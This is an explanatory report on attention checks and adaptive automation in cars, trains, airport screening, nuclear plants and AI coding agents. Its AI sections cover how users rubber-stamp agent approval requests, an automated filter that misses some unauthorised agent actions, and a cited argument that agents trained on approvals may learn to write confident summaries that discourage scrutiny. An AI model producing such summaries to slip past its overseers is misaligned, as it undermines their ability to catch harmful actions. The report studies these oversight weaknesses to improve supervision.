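The stronger warning may still have affected what the sensor measured. In the second half of the month, spells with both hands off the wheel averaged 3.8 seconds in the last group and 11.1 seconds in the first. Volvo considered the shorter spells consistent with its intentions. If the warning shortened them, it brought drivers' hands back to the wheel sooner without stopping drivers from doing other things.

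### Cameras against torque sensors

Torque sensors did badly in both studies, so cameras are the obvious alternative. The American Automobile Association compared the two in 2022, using four cars and test drivers who deliberately stopped paying attention. Cars with cameras warned the drivers about 50 seconds sooner on average than cars that monitored only the steering wheel. This is good evidence that cameras detect feigned inattention faster, but not that they keep ordinary owners more attentive over months of driving. Owners may learn the camera's rules, as the Tesla drivers learned the torque sensor's.

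A crash in San Antonio, Texas, shows what such a rule can allow. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 75 miles per hour when it hit a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. The other car's driver died. At speeds above 65 miles per hour, the Ford's cruise control was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles, and Ford would not have expected the emergency brakes to respond in those conditions, so avoiding the crash depended on the driver.

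NTSB investigators recovered the camera's record of where the driver was looking. In the last five seconds before impact, he looked at the console screen, where the navigation would have been displayed, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. Between and after these glances, he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning in those five seconds.

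The warning timer ran for 5 seconds but restarted whenever the camera detected the driver looking at the road for even 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without getting a warning. That driver would spend 96% of the time looking away and, at the Ford's speed, would travel about 160 metres between glances.

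The San Antonio driver also received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Investigators estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. After each warning, he evidently looked up long enough to satisfy the check but not long enough to recognise a stationary car. The investigators recommended that Ford make its system detect short distractions that add up over time and tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of their face.

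### The Autopilot recall

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had by then spent more than two years investigating Autopilot. According to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, the agency examined roughly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot was on. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

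Tesla began a recall in December 2023, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Among other changes, the recall's software update added a suspension from automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to show sustained attention, according to the recall notice quoted by Teslarati. Lockouts had previously lasted for the rest of one trip. The suspension extended them to later trips, which might deter someone like the driver who was locked out 12 times in a month.

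Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and concerns from preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. This seriously weakens a check meant for people who misuse the system, since they have the least reason to turn it on. The crash count is hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven.

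By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure how many drivers watched the road. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to its inquiry by December 2026.

Some drivers apparently still sleep at the wheel. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi urged the government to act on the misuse of Autopilot and of Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving, which also requires the driver's full attention. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that his letter cited 43 videos identified by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested the system with a blocked camera, or with drivers using hats or sunglasses to defeat it. The videos suggest that the checks do not always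 keep drivers awake, but they cannot show how often the checks fail, because people post unusual events.

### Ratings and rules

The United States has no performance standard for attention checks, though NTSB has called for one. Safety ratings put some pressure on manufacturers. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. IIHS tested the Tesla systems with software from before the recall.

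| Time since the driver disengaged | What IIHS requires |
|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds | A warning of two kinds, such as sound and light |
| Before 20 seconds | A third kind of warning, or the start of an emergency slowdown |
| Within 35 seconds | An emergency slowdown, a call for help and a lockout for the rest of the drive |

Of the 14 systems tested, only Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable. It began sound and visual warnings after 4 seconds and slowed the car after 16. Seven systems gave no two-part warning within the first 15 seconds. None of the 14 met every requirement for monitoring the driver, and BMW's system did not react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face.

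IIHS also gives credit for a form of shared control in which automatic steering stays on while the driver makes small corrections, because physical involvement may help keep the driver mentally engaged. The Tesla systems and General Motors' Super Cruise turned automatic steering off when the driver made such corrections.

Both Ford systems met all the requirements for attention reminders, even though the Mach-E was the model in the San Antonio crash and was rated poor overall. IIHS describes a tester who deliberately kept looking away, whereas the San Antonio driver kept glancing back at the road. A system can therefore do well in such a test and still miss a common pattern of distraction. Nobody has yet shown that drivers of better-rated cars watch the road more.

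To score well with Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, a car must detect repeated short glances away from the road as well as a single long one. The protocol treats a total of about 10 seconds of looking away within 30 seconds as distraction, unless the driver has looked back at the road for long enough in between. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit. Euro NCAP also grades assisted driving separately, giving credit for capable automation only as far as the car keeps the driver engaged. For this reason, Tesla's Model 3 received only a "Moderate" grade in 2020 despite strong technical performance.

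United Nations regulations, which apply in Europe and many other countries but not in the United States, have moved in the same direction. Regulation 79 let drivers take their hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers newer driver-assistance systems and requires them to monitor the driver's eyes as well as readiness to steer. It calls for a warning after the driver has looked away for about 5 seconds at normal driving speeds. Ford used the same interval, so the benefit will depend heavily on how long a driver has to look back at the road before the timer restarts.

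The European Union has also required a distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not they have partial automation. At higher speeds, the warning must come after a driver has looked down for about 3.5 seconds.

### Whether the checks prevent crashes

Crash records cannot yet show which kind of check works best. US manufacturers must report certain crashes involving partial automation, but they do not always learn of them. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum. NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses some crashes and that differences between manufacturers' reports partly reflect how each one collects data. A company that monitors its cars closely may therefore look worse than one that does not.

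The reports that do reach the database often omit important details. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) described how redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn. Without knowing whether the driver received a warning, nobody can tell whether the attention check failed to detect inattention or the driver ignored the warning.

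Insurance records cover many more cars, but they usually show only whether a car had partial automation, not whether it was on. IIHS says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. In 2024, IIHS and an affiliated institute reported finding no convincing sign in data on Nissan and BMW cars that partial automation prevented crashes. These comparisons measure the combined effect of the automation and its attention check. To measure the effect of the check alone, a manufacturer could use a software update to randomly assign different warning rules to otherwise identical cars, then compare how often their drivers looked at the road and crashed.

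## Attention checks in trains, baggage screening and the approval of AI agents' actions

Railways also check their drivers' attention, but their usual device tests a reflex, so a driver can satisfy it without looking at anything, as with a car's torque sensor. Airports and software companies use checks that demand more. An airport screener has to find a picture of a weapon that a computer has inserted into an X-ray image, and a programmer working with an AI agent has to judge whether to allow the agent's next command.

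### A pedal every half minute

A dead-man's handle is a control that the driver must hold down to keep the train moving. If the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes come on. Peter, Fuchs and colleagues pointed out in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (1983) that a dead body, or any heavy enough object, could also hold the handle down.

A timed vigilance device avoids this by making the driver act at intervals. In West German trains, the driver held down a pedal or lever and had to release it briefly at least every 35 seconds. A lamp came on after 30 seconds without a release, a horn sounded after 32.5, and the train braked at 35. Letting go for more than 5 seconds also stopped the train.

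Peter and colleagues interviewed about 50 drivers, who said that operating the device became second nature within months. Most drivers operated it in a steady rhythm, every 10 to 20 seconds, even while concentrating on something else. Some described drivers who had closed their eyes or were snoring but still released the pedal several times before the horn sounded.

The researchers then put people in a dark, silent room with a pedal and recorded their brain activity. One person showed long stretches of drowsiness and light sleep, yet released the pedal at intervals of less than 20 seconds and never received a warning. The recordings showed a brief arousal around each release, often followed by a return to drowsiness, so people were evidently waking just enough to work the pedal.

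The people in these sample recordings had their eyes closed and no train to drive, so the recordings do not show how often this happens on the railway. But Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977) had studied drivers on a working locomotive in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, and they too concluded that the rhythm let drivers operate the device correctly at low levels of vigilance.

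### Alarms answered without memory

Early on 2 March 2024, a loaded iron-ore train ran into the back of a stationary one at 12 km/h near Port Hedland, Western Australia. Nobody was hurt. In each cycle, the train's vigilance device showed warning lights at 70 seconds, sounded an increasingly loud tone from 75 seconds and applied the emergency brakes at 90 seconds if the driver had not acknowledged the alarm. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024), gives the times when the driver acknowledged it.

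| Time | Event | Seconds into the cycle | Distance to the train ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:33:28 | Driver acknowledges tone | 80 | 543 m |
| 4:34:49 | Driver acknowledges tone | 78 | 472 m |
| 4:36:08 | Driver acknowledges tone | 79 | 304 m |
| 4:37:28 | Driver acknowledges tone | 80 | 47 m |
| 4:37:42 | Collision | – | 0 m |

The driver remembered none of the four tones and suspected a microsleep. The driver was on a fourth night shift in a row and had been sleeping badly, with the lights on, after two spider bites in the company's accommodation.

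In a 2019 collision at Jumperkine, a freight train passed a red signal at about 72 km/h and hit a stationary grain train, killing the freight train's driver. The driver had just passed 33 green signals in a row over more than two hours. ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66* (2024) concludes that the driver was probably fatigued and that the vigilance device worked as designed. The driver's responses to its alarms had slowed in the 35 minutes before the red signal, but the device intervened only if the driver failed to respond in time. A device that tracked response times might have detected this slowing, although drivers may also respond slowly because they are busy.

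### Changing what resets the timer

Many vigilance devices also reset when the driver moves the throttle, applies the brakes or sounds the horn. A driver who has just done one of these things is probably awake and has less need of an alarm. This ties the check more closely to the driver's job, as long as the driver is the one operating the controls.

In 2014 two freight trains collided at Hoxie, Arkansas, after the two crew members on one of them had fallen asleep. Both died. NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* lists an automatic horn sequencer among the contributing causes. The train had a vigilance device that was supposed to stop it if the engineer became inactive, but the sequencer, once activated, kept the device from working. Even switching the horn off did not prove that anyone was awake because, as Mary Pat McKay told the board, "automated responses can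 happen when you are not awake" (Insurance Journal, *NTSB*, 2016).

After the Port Hedland collision, the operator, BHP, proposed randomising the intervals between alarms and requiring different inputs when a driver reset the device several times in a row. Random intervals would make the alarm harder to anticipate, but they might not have helped at Port Hedland, where the driver waited for the tone each time and could have answered an unpredictable one just as automatically. Requiring different inputs looks more promising, because the driver did nothing but acknowledge alarms for the last four minutes.

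A more demanding alternative is a small mental task. *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) compared such a task with a conventional alerter, but the first phase of the study had only four students. A mental task might be harder to do half asleep than responding to a conventional alerter, but it could take the driver's attention off the track, and a correct answer would not show that the driver had seen the last signal.

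Railways can also make safety depend less on the driver's attention. The NTSB concluded that positive train control, which can brake a train automatically before it passes a stop signal, would have prevented the Hoxie collision.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airport screeners search X-ray images for weapons and bombs that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which a computer adds a stored image of a prohibited item to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. In the procedure that Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, the computer adds a fictional item to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

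The fictional items test the screener's actual task, because the screener looks at the same kind of image and makes the same decision as for a real weapon. Unlike a train driver's pedal, the button is the right response only to some images, so the screener has to examine each one. Pressing it for every bag would send them all for a search, and never pressing it would miss every fictional item.

The fictional items are also meant to improve detection by making threats less rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in 50%. An airport that adds fictional items to 3% of bags is still much closer to the 1% condition than to the 50% one.

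Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on people's answers increased detection. False alarms also rose, so people may have become more willing to report a target without getting better at seeing one. That could still be worthwhile at an airport, because searching a bag unnecessarily does far less harm than letting a bomb onto an aircraft.

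Screeners can keep detecting threats better after a period of frequent threats ends. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained screeners examined five sets of bags. Threats were common only in the fourth set. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. Similarly, in the engine-gauge experiments, people monitored better for a while after ten minutes of manual work. The baggage experiment tested screeners on only one set after the fourth, so it does not show how long the improvement lasts.

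Inserted test cases may not be the best remedy, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each case.

### From fictional threats to real ones

Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners who are good at finding fictional threats are also good at finding real ones. They analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage.

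Screeners who scored better on the fictional items also found more of the real items in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. Screeners found 79% of the real items on average, so this corresponds to roughly 85% for a screener whose score was one standard deviation above average and 72% for a screener whose score was one standard deviation below.

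Screeners' skill at detecting the fictional items is therefore related to their skill at detecting real ones. This does not show that the check improves detection or keeps screeners attentive, because all of them worked with it. Testing that would require comparable checkpoints without fictional items.

The scores also overstated the screeners' performance, since screeners found a smaller share of real items than of fictional ones. Some fictional items are easy to recognise as fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images containing fictional items and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scene. For example, an item might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons, and the check would then no longer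 test the real task.

Screeners may also learn the images. Scores at Buser's airport rose over the four years, but the study could not determine whether screeners had become better at detection or more familiar with the image library, which changed by as little as 10% a year. As more screeners neared the maximum score, it also became harder to distinguish between them. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, but in the last half-year of the study, 82% had seen too few fictional items for their scores to meet the usual standard of reliability for such decisions.

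Feedback may also lead a screener who rarely sees real threats to treat a bag as safe once the computer reports that it has not added a fictional threat. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason to keep running covert tests with real items.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and running it. Many agents ask the user's permission before certain steps. Answering these requests is part of the supervision, unlike pressing a train driver's pedal, because the user can prevent harm by refusing.

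Users get more approval requests as agents take on longer tasks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Reading 200 requests properly, at 20 seconds each, would take more than an hour a day.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 97% of these requests, up from the 93% the company reported earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness. But by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

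To test how carefully people check an AI agent's requests, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated filter blocked the same command in 89% of cases. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

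This is strong evidence that people can approve a dangerous command without noticing, but the exact rate may not apply to ordinary users. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The drop over a session may not be due entirely to fatigue, since people who completed 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the filter the default.

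Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval. They may have read plans more carefully because plans came less often and were easier to compare with what they wanted. They may also have had more to object to, since a plan can be safe but still not what the user had in mind.

### Asking less often

Anthropic's filter, called auto mode, allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the others. After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. If the filter blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

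An alternative would be to show the user every action the filter blocks. In an earlier test, the filter blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous.

| Arrangement | Requests the user sees | Share that are dangerous | Dangerous actions the user never sees |
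|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Ask only about actions the filter blocks | about 48 | about 17% | about 2 |

Someone who was asked about every action and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones would stop between one and two of the 10. With the filter, that person would stop as many by catching about 16% of the dangerous actions shown. This seems achievable because there are so few requests and a much larger share of them are dangerous, but the prediction comes from research on alarms and rare targets, and Anthropic's experiment did not test it.

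Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. However, users chose their own settings and may have used them for different work. Auto mode also hands most decisions to a machine, so the comparison cannot show whether people judge better when asked less often.

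Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose considering the supervisor's workload as well as the risk. In their example, a submarine technician oversees an AI that investigates security alerts on a network of nearly a thousand devices. The system would estimate how busy the technician was from the submarine's depth, its manoeuvres and the number of nearby vessels. It could then handle an alert itself, show the technician the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, request a full review or send the case ashore. When the technician was busy, it would pass on fewer low-value alerts.

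This is adaptive automation with a task-load trigger. Conklin and colleagues have not tested it with operators, and they warn that it could teach technicians to approve whatever still reaches them. They therefore propose recording every alert the AI handles alone and making the technician review a sample. But this review is another approval prompt, which the technician could click through unless someone checked the answers.

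### Answering before the machine does

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, arguing that supervising them weakens the abilities that supervision requires. It also describes a possible feedback loop in which an agent trained on users' approvals may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny, because tired users approve whatever reads smoothly. The argument rests on users' accounts and earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation, and the paper reports no new experiment.

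One of its proposed remedies is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an imperfect AI. Some had to decide first and could then change their answer. Others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their acceptance of wrong advice.

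Deciding first can also make people too resistant to advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. They did not take longer overall. Designers therefore need to measure how often people reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice.

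Deciding first works best when the person could do the task unaided. A radiologist can read an X-ray before seeing the AI's opinion, but a programmer can't realistically predict each of an agent's next 200 commands. A more practical approach is for the programmer to write down, before seeing the agent's plan, which files it should change and what it must leave alone. The programmer still needs to know the work well enough to do this usefully, and doctors' experience with AI suggests that such knowledge may fade.

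### Checks with a known answer

Recording a supervisor's answer doesn't show whether it is right. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work, much as airports add fictional weapons to bags. If a supervisor missed too many, the employer could arrange a break, a change of task or more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that planting errors is technically simple, since the testers saw a dangerous command that the agent never ran.

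Planting errors among an agent's requests makes it much harder for users to fake their review. When users approve 97% of requests, clicking "approve" becomes almost as automatic as pressing a train driver's pedal, and an ordinary approval doesn't show whether they read the request. The correct response to a planted error is known and differs from the usual approval. If planted errors are realistic, varied and indistinguishable from real ones, users can catch them reliably only by doing the checking that supervision requires.

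The drawbacks are similar to those at airports. Supervisors may learn to spot the planted errors, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results for surveillance or turn them into a target. Each planted error also takes time away from real work.

Planted errors are also better at testing whether someone notices an obvious danger than whether they can judge a doubtful case. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier test, the filter correctly classified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, might or might not include permission to overwrite its history. An employer would have to find out what the user meant before planting such a case with a known answer.

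## Why adaptive automation has rarely left the laboratory

Few people work with adaptive automation, although Rouse first published on it in 1976. Newer designs are more widely used, with attention checks now in millions of cars and programmers answering approval prompts throughout the workday.

### The record from 2012 to 2026

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, wrote that most adaptive systems were experimental because it was difficult to sense a user's mental state and predict what the user would need next. They expected better sensors to renew interest in research and practice within a few years.

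In aviation, at least, adaptive automation has rarely been put into practice. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, written for a US Army laboratory, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) searched the literature from 2014 to 2023. Of the 133 papers left after screening, only 13 used a working adaptive application. Most of the others were reviews, design specifications or discussions of what such a system might do. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what is in service, but Vogl and colleagues also note that current systems often rely on automation that pilots select by hand. Full automation has advanced faster, and in 2022 a Black Hawk helicopter flew with nobody aboard.

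O'Hara and Higgins likewise found few adaptive systems in real operation in 2020. The nuclear systems they examined changed their level of automation when the operator told them to, which makes them adaptable rather than adaptive.

Bernabei and Costantino (2024), in *Adaptive Automation: status of research and future challenge*, partly disagree that adaptive automation has rarely left the laboratory. After reviewing 181 documents, they found few applications in manufacturing but described adaptive automation as established in aviation and the car industry. They offer thin support for the latter claim, citing an evaluation in a realistic command-and-control setting and the discussion by Hancock and colleagues, neither of which is a survey of systems in service.

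The most recent evidence comes from European air traffic control. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, a prototype assistant that can inform the controller, recommend an action and wait for approval, or start an action that the controller can veto. It chooses among these modes based on the traffic, the controller's task load and the controller's estimated readiness, including short-term predictions of each. But CODA handles only non-critical support tasks. Controllers always keep aircraft apart themselves, so CODA has none of that work to hand back to them.

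### Four systems that designers built

General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor gives operators three levels of automation for normal operation. At the manual level, operators decide and act without the computer's help. At the semi-automated level, the computer monitors the plant and the operators' actions and gives advice, but does not control the plant. At the automatic level, the computer also carries out the actions, except on safety systems, where it prompts the operator to act. Four reactors of this type went into service in Japan between 1996 and 2006.

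The only change the system makes on its own is to switch to manual if the reactor shuts down suddenly or the turbine trips. Separate protection systems still act automatically, but the operators have to take back the rest of the work at a difficult moment, whether or not they have been following what the plant is doing. Adaptive automation is supposed to return work to them before then.

The French utility EDF built FITNESS as a prototype for its next generation of plants. Its designers thought fixed levels of automation were a mistake because the demands on operators vary, so they let operators choose, while the plant was running, which steps of a procedure the computer would carry out. The top display showed the plant's goals, and operators could open more detailed displays, down to single components. FITNESS ran on a simulator, and O'Hara and Higgins report that nobody published an evaluation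 of it.

NuScale, an American company, designed a plant in which as few as six licensed operators would run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. When O'Hara and Higgins visited in 2016, its designers wanted to keep those operators involved. They had divided start-up into sequences, each ending at a checkpoint where the operators would verify the result and start the next sequence. They also planned to have operators periodically do automated tasks by hand to preserve their skills.

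NuScale's checkpoints would come at the same places whether the operator was alert or drowsy. The US regulator certified the 50-megawatt design in 2023, but NuScale and its partners cancelled the first planned US plant, in Idaho, later that year. No NuScale plant appears to have been operating by December 2026, so nobody knows whether crews would check the plant at each checkpoint or click through without checking, as many people do with an AI agent's requests.

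The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US military project, came closest to the original idea. Its software inferred what a helicopter crew was doing and adjusted its help accordingly. The designers had observed that crews spent about a third of their time talking about plans, intentions and who was doing what, so they added a small display of the mission, each pilot's main task and the software's own main task, as the software had inferred them. The crew could correct any that were wrong.

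Four crews flew realistic missions in a simulator, half of them with the display. The pilots rated the display highly and reported less workload with it, but did not rate their own performance any higher. The comparison tested the display rather than the adaptation. The associate does not appear to have entered regular service.

### Help that arrives by itself

One could argue that adaptive automation has spread under other names. The US Air Force began installing an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Feigh and colleagues cite TCAS III, a version of the airliner collision-avoidance system that they describe as taking control of the aircraft when a collision is imminent. It never entered service, but since 2009 Airbus has offered an autopilot mode that flies the climb or descent TCAS commands. Many cars brake automatically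 when the driver does not.

Displays can adapt too. After a sudden reactor shutdown, NuScale's design would silence that reactor's alarms and rearrange the large overview display to show the information the crew needs for that kind of event.

Most of these systems count as adaptive automation, but they all add machine help when people are busy or in danger, and none gives a bored supervisor something to do.

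Systems in use do sometimes return work to people. Claude Code's automatic mode goes back to asking the user for approval after it has blocked several actions. Tesla's lockout hands the steering back to drivers who seem inattentive, but it works largely as a penalty and comes only after a long lapse in attention.

The kind of adaptive automation missing from workplaces is therefore one that returns work to supervisors before anything has gone wrong, to keep them alert and in practice.

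### Triggers that suit a laboratory

In *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2014) judged each kind of trigger by its laboratory results and by whether it would work in a control room. They wrote the report for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre.

| Trigger | Main attraction | Main obstacle in a control room |
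|---|---|---|
| Operator's request | Simple to build, and the operator stays in charge | Deciding when to switch is extra work |
| Critical event | Can act when a person would be too slow | Ignores how busy the operator is |
| Measured performance | Has beaten fixed automation in a few experiments | Supervisors do too little to measure |
| Brain or heart signals | Can be read continuously without interrupting the operator | Intrusive equipment; signals vary between people and from day to day |
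| Model of expected workload | Needs no measurement during operation | May not match the operator's actual workload |

They thought that brain signals had some of the best laboratory results, but advised against using them in control rooms at the time because the equipment was intrusive and the data needed intensive analysis. Their view of the results was generous, because in two of the three experiments described earlier in which someone else's brain activity triggered the switches for some participants, those participants did about as well as the others.

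Equipment has become less of an obstacle. Di Flumeri and colleagues used professional controllers' brain signals to trigger changes in automation, but they first had to calibrate the software for each controller. False triggers remain a problem.

Poor sensors explain why brain-driven automation has stayed in the laboratory, but they don't explain the absence of simpler versions. Returning a task to the operator at a fixed time requires no brain sensors, and in the engine-gauge experiments, people who took the task back this way did about as well as those whose performance triggered the change. An air traffic system could also return flights to the controller whenever traffic was light. Something other than poor sensors must have kept designers from building these simpler systems.

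### Approving a system that keeps changing

A regulator has to decide whether a system is safe before people rely on it. In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes checked whether the US nuclear regulator's guidance would let its staff review an adaptive control room.

Parts of the existing guidance would work for adaptive automation. Of the 13 guidelines examined on testing and validation, eight needed no change. But reviewers had no guidance on how to judge which trigger suits a system, where to set its threshold, how many levels operators can keep track of or how long each level should last. The guidance also applied only to operators whose jobs stay the same. In a test, evaluators normally list the main tasks that operators must perform and score them, but that list changes if the automation changes level partway through.

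Adaptive automation could also require much more testing. Suppose a regulator wants to see crews handle 20 different faults. With fixed automation, that takes 20 scenarios. If the automation can switch among three levels, each fault could occur at any level, which makes 60 scenarios, or just after any of the six possible changes between levels, which adds 120, for a total of 180. If the trigger for these changes depends on the operator's state, two crews may also get different amounts of help with the same fault. Testers could hold the level constant, but then they would not be testing the trigger.

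This is good evidence that missing guidance is an obstacle, at least in American nuclear power, but weaker evidence that it came first. Regulators tend to write guidance for the designs that companies submit, so a shortage of adaptive designs may have caused the shortage of guidance. Authorities have also approved systems that act on their own, such as Airbus's collision-avoidance mode, but that mode responds to another aircraft, so its trigger is the same in a test whoever is flying.

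The EU's aviation safety agency has gone further, and its 2024 concept paper includes a category for AI systems that can re-divide tasks with people in real time. Veyrié and colleagues say CODA is not yet a mature example of such a system. Machine learning adds a further complication, and Vogl and colleagues recommend rigorous certification of any software that uses it in an adaptive aircraft.

### Losing track of who has the task

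A mode error happens when a person acts as if the automation were in one setting when it is in another. Silva and Hansman (2015), whose work O'Hara and Higgins describe, studied how such errors arise with the computers that manage an airliner's flight. The automation may change setting without the pilot noticing, stay the same when the pilot believes it has changed, or change to a different setting from the one the pilot expects.

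In air traffic control, any of these could leave an aircraft unattended. If the computer returned a flight and the controller did not notice, neither would be handling it. The risk should be greater when the machine starts the change, since the person has done nothing to remind them of it. One crew member may also change the setting without the others knowing.

Mode errors have caused fatal accidents. In 2013 Asiana flight 214 struck a seawall at San Francisco, killing three passengers. The crew had not realised that the automatic throttle was no longer controlling the aircraft's speed.

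That aircraft did not have adaptive automation, however. Mode errors are a good reason for caution about adaptive automation, but airlines have used autopilots with many modes for decades despite such accidents, because the benefits are large and obvious.

To reduce the danger, Silva and Hansman recommend making the current mode conspicuous and having crews cross-check it. The helicopter associate's display had a similar purpose. Another approach is a "playbook", in which the operator assigns the automation a named set of tasks, much as a coach calls a play, so everyone knows who is supposed to do what. Le Blanc and Oxstrand considered this kind of delegation the most promising way to let operators change the automation, but said that nobody had shown it would work for a process as complex as a reactor.

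### What operators will accept

*The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023), a review of 14 experimental studies, concluded that operators generally prefer to make changes to the automation themselves. In the robot-arm experiment by Li and colleagues (2013), students said they felt more in control when they made the changes, and that changes triggered by their performance were sometimes confusing. Experienced pilots also tend to prefer automation that waits for their consent.

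People who prefer to control automation don't necessarily use that control well. Sauer, Nickel and Wastell compared adaptable automation with three fixed levels in a simulated process-control task. Le Blanc and Oxstrand report that people performed worst with the adaptable version in every situation except when the automation failed. They tended to choose low levels of automation, which hurt routine performance. In an experiment by Kaber and Riley (1999), people did better when the computer's changes were compulsory than when they could decline them, apparently because considering each suggestion took effort.

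Acceptance may depend on whether the machine takes work from people or gives it to them. In the driving experiment by Cabrall and colleagues, most participants preferred having the machine take over the steering when they looked away, and only one preferred having the steering handed back. They may have objected to the danger of those handovers, but the result still suggests that people mind unrequested help much less than unrequested work. This would explain the success of automatic braking and collision avoidance better than a general dislike of machine-initiated changes does.

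### Authority and blame

Feigh and colleagues distinguish three things that automation can separate: who performs a task, who has the authority to change how it is done, and who is responsible for the outcome. In ordinary adaptable automation, the operator has both the authority and the responsibility. An adaptive system takes over some of the authority, but people usually remain responsible for the outcome.

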